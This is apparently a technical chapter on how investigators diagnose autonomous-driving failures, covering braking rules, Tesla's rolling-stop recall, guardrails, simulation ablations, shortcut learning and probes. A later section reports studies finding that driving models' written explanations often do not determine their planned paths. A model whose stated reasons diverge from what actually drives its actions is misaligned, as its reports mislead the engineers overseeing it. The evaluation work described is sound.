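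If investigators know the four parameters, they can separate the effect of the rule from that of the distance estimate by changing the front car's speed. Two cars might both start braking 32 metres behind a car travelling at 20 m/s. The first estimates distance accurately and has B = 6 m/s². The second overestimates distance by 26% and has B = 8 m/s². The last term of the formula is zero when the vehicle in front is stationary, so the first car then starts braking at 65 metres and the second at 52 metres.

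This no longer works if the parameters are secret. A car that follows the rule but overestimates every gap by 25% starts braking at exactly the same gaps as a car that estimates gaps accurately but has a response time 20% shorter and values of a, b and B 25% higher. The second section describes the same ambiguity in a rule with fewer terms.

A video may also leave out the vehicle that made the car brake. Under RSS, the car applies the rule to each nearby vehicle separately and obeys the lowest of the resulting acceleration limits, so the vehicle in the middle of the picture may have had nothing to do with the braking.

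*On a Formal Model* includes a proof that a car obeying the rule will never hit the car in front, as long as the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than B. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) contains formal safety theorems for cars following one another and for cars meeting head-on. But a proof about the true gap does not protect a car that measures the gap wrongly. If its estimates run 25% long, then when the rule requires 40 metres it will accept a real gap of 32, which in the worst case is 8 metres too short.

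### Tesla's rolling stops

In January 2022 Tesla recalled 53,822 cars with the test version of Full Self-Driving because they could roll through stop signs. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2022), the filing for recall 22V-037, shows that this was a deliberate function. It let a car pass through an all-way stop, a junction where every approach has a stop sign, at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h). All seven of these conditions had to hold:

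- The function was enabled in the car's Full Self-Driving settings.
- The car was approaching an all-way stop.
- It was travelling below 5.6 mph.
- It detected no relevant moving cars near the junction.
- It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there.
- Visibility was sufficient.
- Every road entering the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

If any condition failed, the car would come to a complete stop.

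A witness who saw a Tesla roll through an all-way stop could reasonably have thought that it had missed the stop sign. According to the filing, the car could do this only after identifying the junction as an all-way stop and finding it clear. But if it had failed to detect a pedestrian, it would have wrongly found the junction clear and rolled through because of a bad input to a rule that was working as written.

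The list also shows how an outsider could have tested for the rule without seeing the filing. Testers could have the car approach the same junction with the setting on and then off. They could also compare two junctions that look almost the same to the cameras, one with a 30 mph limit and one with a 35 mph limit. Since only moving cars counted, they could drive another car slowly near the junction and then park it there.

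The 2.5 m/s speed limit in the third condition is a small clue that an engineer wrote the rule. It is a round number in the units engineers use, and a threshold that a network learned from human driving would have no particular reason to fall there.

The behaviour also began and ended with specific firmware releases. Tesla introduced the function on 20 October 2020 with firmware 2020.40.4.10 and, after two meetings with NHTSA, disabled it from 2021.44.30.15 onwards. Tesla knew of no collisions or injuries caused by the function.

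Just over a year later, Tesla recalled all 362,758 cars with the test software. Fortune (2023) lists "not coming to a complete stop" among the regulator's examples of unsafe behaviour at junctions. Tesla had promised to keep the rolling-stop function disabled in every later release, so the explanation for a rolling stop in 2021 may be wrong for one in 2023. The later car might have missed the sign, followed some other rule, or learned the behaviour from human drivers, who often roll through stop signs.

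### How reliable the outward signs are

The recall illustrates some outward signs of a written rule. The behaviour changes abruptly at a fixed speed or distance, doesn't depend on what the other vehicle looks like, and starts or ends with a software release. A change at the edge of a mapped area is another sign, but all of these signs can mislead.

A learned model can acquire a sharp threshold. Human drivers change their behaviour where the speed limit changes, and a network trained on their driving may do the same. Engineers can also train a model to follow a rule. Agarwal (2026) describes in *Compound AI* how General Motors can use training rewards that penalise collisions and boundary violations to keep the model's behaviour in line with explicit rules. A model trained this way might stop abruptly at a boundary even if nothing in the car checked for one. Hawkins (2026) writes in *Nvidia’s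 head of autonomous driving opens up about his plan* that Tesla now relies exclusively on end-to-end networks. If so, a sharp threshold in a current Tesla is more likely to be learned than hand-coded.

A written rule can also produce behaviour that looks gradual. Suppose a car brakes when it estimates the gap at less than 40.4 metres, and its estimate varies randomly from run to run with a standard deviation of 2 metres. It will brake on 16% of runs at a true gap of 42.4 metres, on half of them at 40.4 and on 84% at 38.4. A plot of these results would show a smooth curve, although the rule has a fixed threshold.

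If a system responds the same way to a white van and a red car at the same gap, that is only weak evidence of a rule. A rule like RSS takes only distances and speeds as inputs, so it would ignore appearance, but a well-trained model should also ignore paint. A response that varies with appearance doesn't exclude a rule either, because appearance can affect the distance estimate the rule uses. If the system estimates distance from an assumed width, as one of the cars in the track test did, it will overestimate the distance to an 80% replica, and a rule that should apply at 40.4 metres will take effect at 32.3.

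Map boundaries are informative when the road looks the same on both sides. The interviewer at The Verge mentions that Super Cruise, the driver-assistance system in his Cadillac, works on mapped roads. If such a system switched off halfway along a uniform stretch of motorway, a written rule would be the natural explanation, although a learned model could also be responding to the map. Waymo, for example, treats its maps as an input alongside its sensors. Replaying a drive with the same sensor data and a different map would show whether the map affected the behaviour, but not whether a rule or a network was using it.

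A software update is weak evidence unless someone documents what changed. The rolling-stop case is unusually clear because Tesla named the function it removed in its filing.

Exact numerical predictions provide a stronger test. With the parameters used above, RSS requires a gap of 14.1 metres when both cars travel at 10 m/s, 40.4 metres at 20 m/s and 79.1 metres at 30 m/s. If investigators calculated these gaps from published settings before the test, and the car then started braking at them, it would very probably be using the rule or a model that engineers had trained to imitate it.

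### Hidden abilities and hidden deficits

A guardrail can make a capable model look incapable. For example, a model that can judge gaps in traffic well may still merge timidly if a guardrail limits its acceleration. During her ride in the Mercedes, Se noticed brief hesitations, excessive politeness and a little ghost braking (braking for no visible reason). She doesn't say which stack caused these, so her observations describe the car's performance and not the model's abilities.

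A guardrail can also make a poor model look good. Suppose a model fails to brake for one stopped vehicle in ten, and the guardrail catches 19 out of 20 of these failures. The car then fails once in 200 approaches. According to the previous section, a claim of 95% reliability needs 59 successful stops in a row. The car has a 74% chance of achieving this, while the model alone would have a 0.2% chance. The claim would be true of the car but not of the model, which would matter if the manufacturer put the same model in a vehicle with a weaker guardrail.

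The guardrail may do worse than 19 out of 20 when it matters most, which is when the model misses a vehicle. If both stacks use the same cameras, glare from low sun can make both miss the same vehicles.

The same problem affects conclusions from a fleet's safety record. Waymo's head of onboard software told Axios that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar at the scale it operates. If he is right, Waymo's record reflects both the model and the structure around it, so it can't show how the model would drive alone. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, gave a similar reason for keeping a classical stack beside Alpamayo, the company's learned driving model. "We don't know what it can't do," he said in a video that Hawkins describes. He could not learn the model's limits from millions of safe miles driven with the classical stack switched on.

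### Finding which component set the command

The most direct evidence is a log that records, on the same clock, the model's proposed path, whether the guardrail accepted or overrode it, and the final command. If the log shows that the model proposed a steady 20 m/s and the guardrail replaced this with braking at 4 m/s², the guardrail produced the braking.

The ghost braking in the Mercedes has at least three possible causes. The model may have planned to slow down, the classical stack may have rejected the model's path, or the car may have switched between two paths with slightly different speeds. A log would distinguish these causes. Knowing that the car usually follows the model's path doesn't help much, because ghost braking is rare and may happen mainly when the car isn't following that path.

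Timing is a weaker clue. Wu told The Verge that a classical stack usually takes several hundred milliseconds to respond, while NVIDIA's model takes less than 100. At 20 m/s, a car that responds 0.2 seconds later starts braking 4 metres further along the road. Braking points can easily vary by that much between runs, so a single video can't show which stack was responsible.

Even a complete log only identifies the component that acted. The model might have braked a moment later anyway. To find out whether the guardrail made a difference, investigators need paired runs that are identical except that the guardrail is on in one and off in the other:

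| Guardrail on | Guardrail off | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes | Does not brake | The guardrail caused the braking |
| Brakes | Brakes | The model brakes without the guardrail, which might also have been enough by itself |
| Does not brake | Brakes | The guardrail held the braking back |
| Does not brake | Does not brake | The guardrail made no difference |

Testers should do these runs on a closed course or in simulation, because switching off a safety layer in traffic is dangerous. A simulator can start both runs from the same moment, which removes most of the random variation. But if the guardrail has its own sensors, the simulator has to imitate all of them, and an unrealistic radar signal, for example, could trigger a veto that would never happen on the road.

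A test that switches off the guardrail must leave the rest of the system unchanged. In the design that Agarwal describes, the guardrails and the part of the model that generates paths can both use the same list of detected objects, so cutting off that list to disable the guardrails would also change how the model drives. Leaving the guardrail running and ignoring its output is safer.

Occasional behaviour takes many runs to diagnose. If a car brakes for no apparent reason on one pass in 20 under a certain bridge, the calculation in the previous section shows that investigators need 59 passes in a row without such braking, with the guardrail off, before they can be fairly confident that the guardrail was involved.

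If the guardrail did cause the braking, the investigators still have to check the numbers it used. Suppose it braked because it recorded a gap of 35 metres when the rule required 40.4. If a survey also gives 35 metres, the guardrail worked as designed, and any objection to the braking should be about the rule's parameters. If the survey gives 45 metres, the actual gap satisfied the rule and the distance estimate was wrong.

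## Replacing parts and changing scenes in simulation

A simulator holds the true position of every object in its scene, so investigators can test whether a car still fails when its distance estimates are perfect. In a modular system, they restart a failed run from the same moment with the same traffic, but replace the object list that perception passes to the planner with each object's true position, size and speed. If the car now stops in time, the failure depended on perception errors. If it still crashes, better perception alone would not have prevented the collision.

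Perfect perception corrects several kinds of error at once, so a narrower replacement is a better test of how well the system estimates distance. Investigators can correct the position of every object the system detected and leave out the objects it missed. *The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (Pham Cong and Luong, 2026) uses this as a control condition. If the correction prevents a collision, the system had got a position wrong, but if only adding the missed objects prevents it, detection had failed.

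### Dividing the credit between two parts

Suppose a car fails in 12% of simulated runs. Investigators replace its perception with the truth, or its controller with a better one, or both:

| | Original controller | Better controller |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated positions | 12% | 6% |
| True positions | 5% | 4% |

Substituting true perception first cuts failures by 7 points, and the better controller then cuts another 1. In the reverse order, the controller cuts 6 points and true perception another 2. Averaging over the two orders gives perception (7 + 2)/2 = 4.5 points and the controller (6 + 1)/2 = 3.5, which add up to the full improvement of 8. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value.

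The average divides credit between the parts and doesn't count the failures each one caused. The separate improvements of 7 and 6 points total 13, but making both replacements prevents only 8 points of failures. As long as neither replacement makes a successful run fail, at least 5 points must be failures that either one would have prevented. An example would be a crash in which the system overestimated a distance and the brakes were also slow. Asking which part was the real cause of such a failure makes little sense, and engineers could repair whichever is cheaper to fix. The 4% of runs that fail even with both replacements need another explanation, such as a bad prediction or planning rule.

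Perception's lead over the controller, 4.5 points to 3.5, is also uncertain. This gap always equals the difference between the two single-replacement failure rates, here 6% and 5%. With 1,000 independent runs of each, the gap has a standard error of about one point, so it could easily be due to chance.

### Results from closed-loop studies

Investigators have to run these tests in closed loop, where the car's actions change what it meets next. Pham Cong and Luong did so with PDM-Lite, a planner that follows written rules, on 219 routes from Bench2Drive, a set of short test drives in the open simulator CARLA. They measured its driving score, the percentage of the route it completes, reduced for each infraction. With a low-resolution detector, the score was 4.2 points lower than with true perception (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 6.8). Running the detector at full resolution recovered only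 0.9 points, and the interval for that gain included zero.

The effect of a single correction was much harder to measure. Pham Cong and Luong started pairs of runs from 172 frames and, in one run of each pair, used the better detector for only that frame. Over the next eight seconds, the penalty for bad braking differed by a median of 83 between the two runs, but it also differed by 63 between two runs of the identical system. One successful rerun with true perception is therefore weak evidence, and investigators have to repeat the runs both with and without the correction.

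Better perception can make a car drive worse. Pham Cong and Luong show a recorded scene in which the low-resolution detector missed a bus beside the car's path. The higher-resolution detector found the bus, but the system wrongly estimated that it was in the car's path, so the controller braked hard. This position error had no effect when the bus went undetected. Across several datasets and planners, when the better detector changed the score for a single decision, the change was for the worse 34–62% of the time.

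*Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) reports a test closer to replacing the controller. It adds a layer that adjusts and then executes the path from VAD, an end-to-end planner. Over 220 routes, the driving score rose by 13.6 points and collisions fell from 117 to 97. The car also travelled further, so collisions per kilometre fell more steeply, from 8.19 to 5.62.

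The added layer changes the path as well as executing it, so the gain can't all be credited to control. On the first 36 routes, removing only the execution part raised collisions from 10 to 16. Removing a term that encourages progress cut collisions from 10 to 2 but also cut completed routes from 22 to 15, so collision counts alone are not enough to compare the versions.

### Injecting errors of known size

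Investigators can also start with perfect perception and add errors until the car fails. Under the first section's braking rule, a car travelling at 20 m/s starts braking 82 metres from a stopped vehicle. If the brakes take half a second to act and then deliver 5 m/s², the car needs 50 metres to stop. If perception overestimates distances by 25%, the car starts braking at 65 metres and stops with 15 metres to spare. At 60% it stops with a metre to spare, and at 70% it hits the vehicle. If the system's logged errors in such scenes never exceed 15%, distance error alone can't explain a collision there.

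The kind of error matters as well as its size. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) tested six kinds of false perception in a simulator. Missed detections, blind regions, phantom objects, delays and angular drift all significantly raised the odds of a collision. Linear drift brought the car significantly closer to other objects but didn't significantly raise those odds in the scenario tested, though it might have in a scenario with smaller safety margins.

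Adding random noise to each object separately poorly imitates a real detector. A camera-based detector may report the same vehicle twice, at different distances along one line of sight. In *EMPERROR*, Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues (2024) trained a network to imitate the errors of three detectors, then searched for plausible errors that would do the most harm. These raised a learned planner's collision rate by up to 85%. Because the search targeted harmful errors, the figure shows how vulnerable the planner is, but not how often such errors occur on the road.

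### What investigators do with an end-to-end model

An end-to-end model has no natural place to insert the true distance to a van. Its parts exchange dense features, according to *Comfortably Stuck* (2026). These are large arrays of learned numbers, and an investigator can't correct the distance without knowing which numbers encode it, if any do. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that some models trained end to end keep explicit intermediate outputs, such as objects or lanes. Investigators can replace those outputs with the true values, but the path will change only if the planning layers use them.

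Editing the scene is a more widely applicable method. A real drive has only one outcome, but *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) runs the same CARLA world twice, changing the car's motion and replaying everything else identically. Some newer models give reasons for their actions in words. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) removes the object a model named as its reason and runs the model again. If the path stays the same, the stated reason probably didn't determine it.

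Edited scenes can also serve as training data. *CriticalScenes* (Theocharous and Caesar, 2026) turned ordinary recorded drives into photorealistic near-collisions and trained two end-to-end planners, SparseDrive and UniAD, on them. SparseDrive's collision rate on a separate closed-loop benchmark fell from 52.7% to 28.2%. UniAD improved substantially in open-loop tests, which compare planned paths with recorded driving, but only modestly in closed loop. As with any retraining, these results show what the architectures can learn, but they don't identify which ability the original networks lacked.

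Investigators can also work with a model's intermediate features. *FlowSim* (2026) describes a simulator that makes scenes easier to change by predicting these features without drawing any images. In one example, a car ahead drives on instead of stopping at a red light, and the model's outputs change accordingly. The simulator learns to reproduce the features that the model would have computed from real images, including any mistakes in them, so it doesn't supply perfect perception.

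### Comparison with a planner that knows the truth

A fourth method compares the end-to-end model with a privileged planner, which receives the true state of the simulated world. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) and *PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) tested their planners on the same 20 long CARLA routes. The results below are for versions that had not trained in the town where those routes are, and the score is adjusted for route length.

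| Planner | Input | Score |
|---|---|---|
| TransFuser v6, learned | Cameras, lidar and radar | 4.0 |
| PlanT 2.0, learned | True objects | 13.4 |
| PDM-Lite, written rules | True objects | 58.5 |

PlanT 2.0 learned by imitating PDM-Lite and received the true objects as input, yet it scored far below PDM-Lite. Most of the gap between TransFuser v6 and PDM-Lite may therefore come from learned planning rather than perception. But comparing PlanT 2.0 with TransFuser v6 isn't a clean replacement test, because they differ in architecture and training data as well as input.

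Nguyen and colleagues also show that a gap between a sensor-based planner and a privileged one doesn't measure perception error. They kept TransFuser v5's sensors and architecture and changed only its training demonstrations, so that the expert no longer reacted to things the car's sensors couldn't detect. The driving score on a set of medium-length routes rose from 22.5 to 34.1. On the same routes, adding radar to TransFuser v6's cameras raised the score from 43 to 52. Better distance estimates may explain that gain, but radar also helps detect objects and measure their speed.

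PlanT 2.0 takes a list of objects as its input, so Gerstenecker and colleagues could move or delete objects and see how the plan changed. They moved a construction site from the car's lane to the opposite one, and the planner still swerved as if the site were in its own lane. They then removed the cones but left the warning sign in the road, and the planner failed to react. The planner had received the true positions both times, but it had learned a fixed response to cones. Video alone would suggest that the car had misjudged or missed an obstacle.

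PlanT 2.0 also sometimes clipped an obstacle after returning to its lane too early. Gerstenecker and colleagues ruled out the controller because PDM-Lite uses the same one without this problem. That leaves the planned path as the source of the error. They attribute it to PDM-Lite passing very close to obstacles, which leaves a model that imitates it little room for error.

### Good scores without the ability

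Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, tested a small planning network called AD-MLP that received no camera or lidar data. Its only input was the ego state, which is the car's own speed, acceleration, steering and recent motion. On nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives used as a standard test, its paths had an average error about 20% lower than those of planners that used perception. Li and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, confirmed that ego state dominated results on this test. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) summarises Li and colleagues' finding that removing the perception input left the reported values almost unchanged.

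Arithmetic helps to explain this. A car at a steady 10 m/s covers 30 metres in three seconds, and gentle braking at 0.5 m/s² shortens that by only 2.25 metres. A network that predicts the car will continue as before is therefore nearly right most of the time. If the human driver has already begun to brake for a pedestrian, the network can also use the recorded deceleration to plan a stop without seeing the pedestrian.

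De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, had already identified the general problem that a network imitating a driver may mistake an effect of the driver's action for its cause. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) retells the example of a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network that can see the light may learn to brake only when it is on. It will match the recorded driving very well, but when it drives on its own it will never start to brake, because the light comes on only after braking has begun. De Haan and colleagues observed this confusion in realistic tasks but tested their remedy only in simpler synthetic ones.

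The problem still affects planners. Gerstenecker and colleagues left the current speed out of PlanT 2.0's input because including it led to causal confusion and lower scores, but the planner learned another shortcut. It was trained on driving by PDM-Lite, which pulls out to pass an obstacle only when the road is clear, so it learned that a turned car means a clear road. When the researchers turned the car by 10–15° in front of oncoming traffic, the planner's intended speed jumped to that of normal driving. Monitors can depend on ego state too. The collision-warning probe in *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) lost the most accuracy when researchers deleted the ego inputs.

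*CausalAgents* (2022) introduced a test for models that predict how road users will move. Researchers delete the road users that don't affect a given vehicle, and a robust model's prediction should stay the same. They also delete those that do affect it, to check that the model responds to them. A parked car may belong to either group, because it can block a lane. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), Jeon and colleagues removed surrounding vehicles at random, which should make driving easier.

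These results are now history, and newer benchmarks are much harder to pass with ego state alone. Nguyen and colleagues give scores for three of them:

| Benchmark | Ego state only | Their camera-based model | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM v1 | 65.6 | 86.4 | 94.5 (human) |
| NAVSIM v2 | 12.7 | 31.4 | 51.3 (privileged planner) |
| WOD-E2E | 7.31 | 7.76 | 8.10 (human) |

NAVSIM v1 scores a planned path for safety and progress, and v2 adds artificial views from positions near the planned endpoint. WOD-E2E uses human ratings of paths in rare, dangerous situations, but its scores are close together, so a score of 7.3 does not necessarily show that a planner perceives anything. AD-MLP does far worse in closed loop, where *DriveE2E* (2025) reports that it succeeded in only 1% of scenarios. AD-MLP also had the largest open-loop error of the planners tested, which suggests that open-loop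 tests can be informative if the recorded drives are varied enough.

A driving model can score well and still fail to respond to a pedestrian. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) erased a pedestrian from real images and compared the plans that six models made with and without the pedestrian. An independent detector found the pedestrian in every original image and in 8.5% of the edited ones. In 787 cases, the plan made without the pedestrian came within a metre of where the pedestrian would be. The pedestrian's presence shifted the plan by at least half a metre and increased the average clearance by at least as much in only 15 of these cases (1.9%). One model, DiffusionDrive, rarely reached the pedestrian because it planned to travel about half as far as a human driver. In a related test on nuScenes, erasing the pedestrian changed the usual open-loop error by at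 most 7 centimetres.

These results don't show that the six models would run people over. The test was open-loop and covered 2.5 seconds from a single moment, and a model that kept replanning might brake later. The recording car was also stationary in most of the scenes, so Yang and colleagues set the speed input to 4 or 8 m/s. A model that uses several successive images would have received images from a stationary car with the speed input of a moving one.

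### Automated searches for the cause of a crash

*ACAV* (2024) describes a tool that does some of this diagnostic work by searching accident recordings for the events that caused the crash. The tool identified them in 103 of 110 recordings from Apollo, Baidu's driving software. Its developers also tested it on 1,206 recordings from systems in which they had planted specific faults, and report that it identified the causes correctly. Planted faults make a good test because the answer is known, but a real crash may happen only when several causes combine.

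In *ROCAS*, Feng, Ye and colleagues (2024) look for causes by altering both the physical scene and the software. They cite a real case in which Tesla's Autopilot braked hard because it recognised a stop sign pictured on a roadside billboard. Removing the billboard in simulation would show whether it had triggered the braking. Changing the software, for instance to ignore stop signs that aren't on its map, would show whether the company could have prevented the braking. The billboard and the software could both count as causes, but the company can change only the software.

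*Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) manually analyzes a simulated crash in which Apollo detected a pedestrian only 45% of the time over four seconds, and reliably only from about half a second before impact. Poor detection is the obvious explanation, but the log alone can't confirm it. Rerunning the scene with the pedestrian's true position supplied for those four seconds would test it. A more cautious planner might also have slowed down after the first few detections, in which case this would be another failure that either of two repairs could have prevented.

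### How far to trust the simulator

Unrealistic images can bias the replacement test towards blaming perception. In the two-by-two example, only the runs with estimated positions depend on the simulator's images. Suppose poor images added 3 points to the 12% failure rate and 1 point to the 6% rate. With realistic images, the rates would be 9% with neither replacement, 5% with either one and 4% with both. Perception would then lose its lead over the controller, and each would get 2.5 points of credit.

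Small details of simulated images can affect the results. Van Dijk and de Croon found that MonoDepth needed a dark shadow to detect some objects, so a simulator that drew weak shadows could cause failures that would not happen on a road. The difference between simulated and real images can also affect a system trained in simulation and tested on real images. Yang and colleagues ran SimLingo, which had trained in CARLA, on real images. In the scenes where its plan shifted most, the plan moved towards the pedestrian more often than away. They attribute part of this to the difference between simulated and real images.

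*Industrial-Grade Sensor Simulation via Gaussian Splatting* (2025) describes a way to isolate the effect of simulated images. The researchers reran 50 recorded drives in simulation and measured how far the car drifted from its original path. In one condition they gave the planner the real car's perception results, and in the other the car's software interpreted simulated images. Simulated traffic and vehicle dynamics can cause drift in both conditions, so any additional drift in the second comes from the images or from how the software interprets them.

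*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) recommends comparing the performance of several systems in simulation and in reality. A correlation close to 1 means that the simulator predicts which system will do better, but the simulated failure rates could still be wrong. For example, the correlation is perfect if four systems fail in 2%, 4%, 6% and 8% of real runs but in 1%, 2%, 3% and 4% of simulated ones. The simulator could also rank whole systems correctly while producing too many failures from one cause and too few from another.

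A simulator can also contain clues that real roads lack. In one CARLA scenario, a parked car pulls out in front of the test car. PlanT 2.0 appears to anticipate this, because it starts to slow before the parked car moves. Gerstenecker and colleagues point out that the arrangement of parked cars is unique to this scenario, so the planner can recognise the scenario in advance. When they placed the test car less than 6 metres from the vehicle that was about to pull out, PlanT 2.0 planned to drive on at 36 km/h.

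## Reading distance and other quantities out of the network

Observers without access to a car's software often judge its perception by the dashboard display. Tangermann, in *If You Pay Attention to Tesla’s FSD Map on the Dashboard*, relays a Rolling Stone reporter's account of riding in a Tesla Model 3 with Full Self-Driving on. The car belonged to Dan O'Dowd, one of Tesla's most outspoken critics, and his campaign's PR firm supplied the driver, Arthur Maltin. Maltin pointed out that the screen showed two women as one person, vehicles appearing and disappearing, and parked cars moving around. He blamed Tesla's reliance on cameras.

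Maltin had a motive to make the car look bad, but anyone in the passenger seat can check such observations. The weak step is inferring how the car drives from what its screen shows, because this assumes that the car plans its path from the objects it displays.

### What a dashboard display can show

A driving network can compute several outputs from the same internal activations. Its early layers produce these activations from camera images, then one branch uses them to plan a path and another uses them to identify objects to show on the screen. If the early layers fail to detect a pedestrian, both outputs can be wrong, but a mistake in the display branch alone doesn't affect the path.

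A display can also exaggerate small changes. Suppose the software draws a vehicle only when the display branch gives it a confidence of at least 0.5. If the confidence falls from 0.52 to 0.48, the vehicle disappears from the screen, though the activations have hardly changed. Software that removes duplicate detections may merge two people standing close together into one. A parked car that jumps by 30 cm between frames looks alarming on the screen, but may not matter to a car passing 2 metres away.

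Tesla warns on the *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* page of its Model Y manual that the display "may not be a holistic representation" of what the software takes into account. This fits Elluswamy's 2025 statement that every output except the control actions is auxiliary. He added that these outputs can help the network predict the right control actions. For example, training a network to locate vehicles may improve the early layers, which the path also depends on, even if the car never uses those locations to plan.

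In 2026 Elluswamy described the extra outputs as something like reasoning traces that help produce the correct action. He said engineers can trace a wrong action to a failure of understanding in the reasoning. In an earlier post on X, which wallstreetcn's *Tesla's AI Head Reveals for the First Time the Methodology Behind FSD* (2025) reproduces in translation, he described intermediate outputs that people can interpret and added that these can also serve as reasoning, depending on the context.

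An error in one of the network's outputs can change the path if the network produces that output first and then plans with it, but not if the output comes from a side branch. An investigator would therefore need to know which outputs came before the action on that particular drive. The touchscreen may show some of these outputs, but neither the manual nor Elluswamy confirms it.

The display's highlights may be more informative. According to Tesla, they mark priorities that the software is "actively controlling for" at that moment. If the car brakes for no visible reason while the screen highlights an empty patch of road, the highlight is a good clue to the cause. But the manual doesn't explain how the software chooses what to highlight, and the highlights might come from a separate branch that only predicts what the car is responding to. Testers could check this on a closed course by putting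 out two soft targets and removing the highlighted one. If the car drives exactly as before, the highlight was misleading.

Passengers can also test whether flicker on the screen is related to the driving by filming the screen and recording the car's acceleration. Suppose the car brakes or swerves within a second of 12 out of 200 flickers (6%), and also in 6% of seconds chosen at random from similar stretches of road. Then the flicker doesn't help predict the driving. If the car braked or swerved within a second of 60 of the flickers instead, the screen and the path would probably share a source of error, although glare could be disturbing two separate branches of the network at once.

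A correct display is stronger evidence than a faulty one. During the Rolling Stone ride, Maltin had to stop the car from hitting a recycling bin. If the screen had shown the bin in the right place beforehand, the car's computer would have had the bin's position somewhere, and investigators could move on to how the car planned its path. If the screen had not shown the bin, the network might have missed it, or the display might not have drawn it.

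### Explanations written by the driving model

Vision-language-action models take in images and text, and output both text and a path. A driving model of this kind might explain its actions by writing "slowing for the stopped van ahead". But it may produce the text and the path from the same activations without using the text to choose the path. The explanation therefore may not give the real cause, although it looks like better evidence than a picture on a screen because it is worded as a cause.

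*More Than Meets the Eye* (2025) tested whether a driving model's written reasoning determines its plan by training models on different inputs. The researchers built a set of questions and answers from nuPlan, a collection of driving data, with step-by-step reasoning that matched the planned path. Leaving out the reasoning changed planning scores only slightly, while leaving out the ego state and navigation information caused large drops. The researchers proposed that the models learn to write reasoning as a by-product of training, and that it doesn't determine the plan.

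That experiment compares different models, which limits what it can show. A model trained without reasoning may learn another way to plan equally well, even if a model trained with reasoning depends on it. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* makes this objection and proposes a more direct test. The test keeps the model and the scene fixed, changes the meaning of the written reasoning, and checks whether the path changes to match.

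*CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports an intervention of this kind, in which researchers inserted reasons for emergency braking, turning or accelerating hard in the same scene. The paths were nearly identical whenever the model had either camera images or a record of the car's recent motion. Removing the reasoning altogether also barely changed the paths of the two models tested, as long as they kept both the images and the motion record.

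A car travelling at 10 m/s covers 30 metres in three seconds at a steady speed, but if it brakes at 4 m/s² it stops after 12.5 metres. A model that acted on "brake hard" should therefore move the end of its path by 17.5 metres. If the endpoint moves by only 20 centimetres, the text has almost no influence. Testers should also run the model several times with the original text, because some models' outputs are partly random.

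The researchers conclude that these models produce language in parallel with the path, not as a step towards it. Their results also fit a model that uses the text but gives it little weight when the images contradict it. A good driver told to brake hard on an empty road might also keep driving. A fairer test would use scenes where two actions are both reasonable, such as passing a stopped van or waiting behind it, and insert a reason for each. If the path still doesn't change, the model is ignoring its stated reasons even when the images don't contradict them.

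These are research models, and Tesla's may behave differently. In 2025 Elluswamy said that Tesla's model could write out its reasoning and then choose an action consistent with it, or skip the reasoning when it would take too long. According to the X post that wallstreetcn translates, a smaller version of the reasoning model was already running in FSD version 14. If engineers ask the model after a crash why it braked late, the answer cannot have caused the late braking. Even if the model wrote its reasoning before it acted, engineers would have to edit that text and rerun the scene to find out whether the path depended on it.

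An explanation that had no effect on the path can still show what information the network had. If the model outputs "stopped van, about 60 metres" and the surveyed distance is 62, the network probably had some information about the van's distance. The model might also produce this answer without information from the scene, since many driving scenes contain a vehicle ahead at a typical distance. Testing it with blank images would show how often such answers are correct.

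### Training a probe for distance

A developer doesn't have to rely on what the network displays or writes, and can train a probe on its activations instead. To make a probe for the distance Z to the vehicle ahead, the developer would:

1. Record ordinary drives together with the true distance, measured by lidar or another instrument whose output the network doesn't receive.
2. Run the network on the recordings without changing its weights, and save the activations of one layer for each frame as a list of numbers, h.
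3. Divide the recordings into training, validation and test sets by drive. Frames a tenth of a second apart are almost identical, so a random split by frame would put near-copies of the test frames into the training set.
4. Find the weights w and the offset c for which w·h + c comes closest to ln Z on the training set.
5. Use the validation set to choose the layer and other settings, then measure the error once on the test set.

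In step 4, developers usually add a penalty on large weights, so that the probe doesn't fit accidents of the training data. They minimise

Σ(w·hᵢ + c − ln Zᵢ)² + λ|w|²,

where i runs over the frames and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Using the logarithm of the distance makes a 10% error count equally at 20 metres and at 100.

The developer should report errors separately for each distance range. Suppose 90% of the test frames show a vehicle closer than 40 metres, with an average error of 1.5 metres, and the other 10% show one farther away, with an average error of 20 metres. The overall average is only 3.4 metres, even though the probe is nearly useless at the distances that matter for braking at speed.

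A low error can have other explanations than a distance estimate inside the network. Four controls help to exclude them:

| Control | What the developer does | Result that should cause doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Raw input | Trains the same kind of probe on the car's speed, or on a shrunken camera image | It does about as well as the probe on the network |
| Untrained network | Uses activations from a network of the same design with random weights | Training the network made little difference |
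| Shuffled labels | Gives each drive the recorded distances from another drive | The probe still does better than a guess at the average |
| Unseen locations | Tests on roads and towns absent from the probe's training data | The error rises sharply |

The speed baseline is especially important. If most drivers in the recordings keep a gap of about 1.5 seconds, the gap is about 15 metres at 10 m/s and 30 metres at 20 m/s. A probe could then predict distance fairly well from activations that encode only the car's speed. The developer can check for this with scenes that don't follow this pattern, such as a fast car approaching a stationary vehicle. Ego state can make a probe's results misleading in the same way that it lets planners do well without perception.

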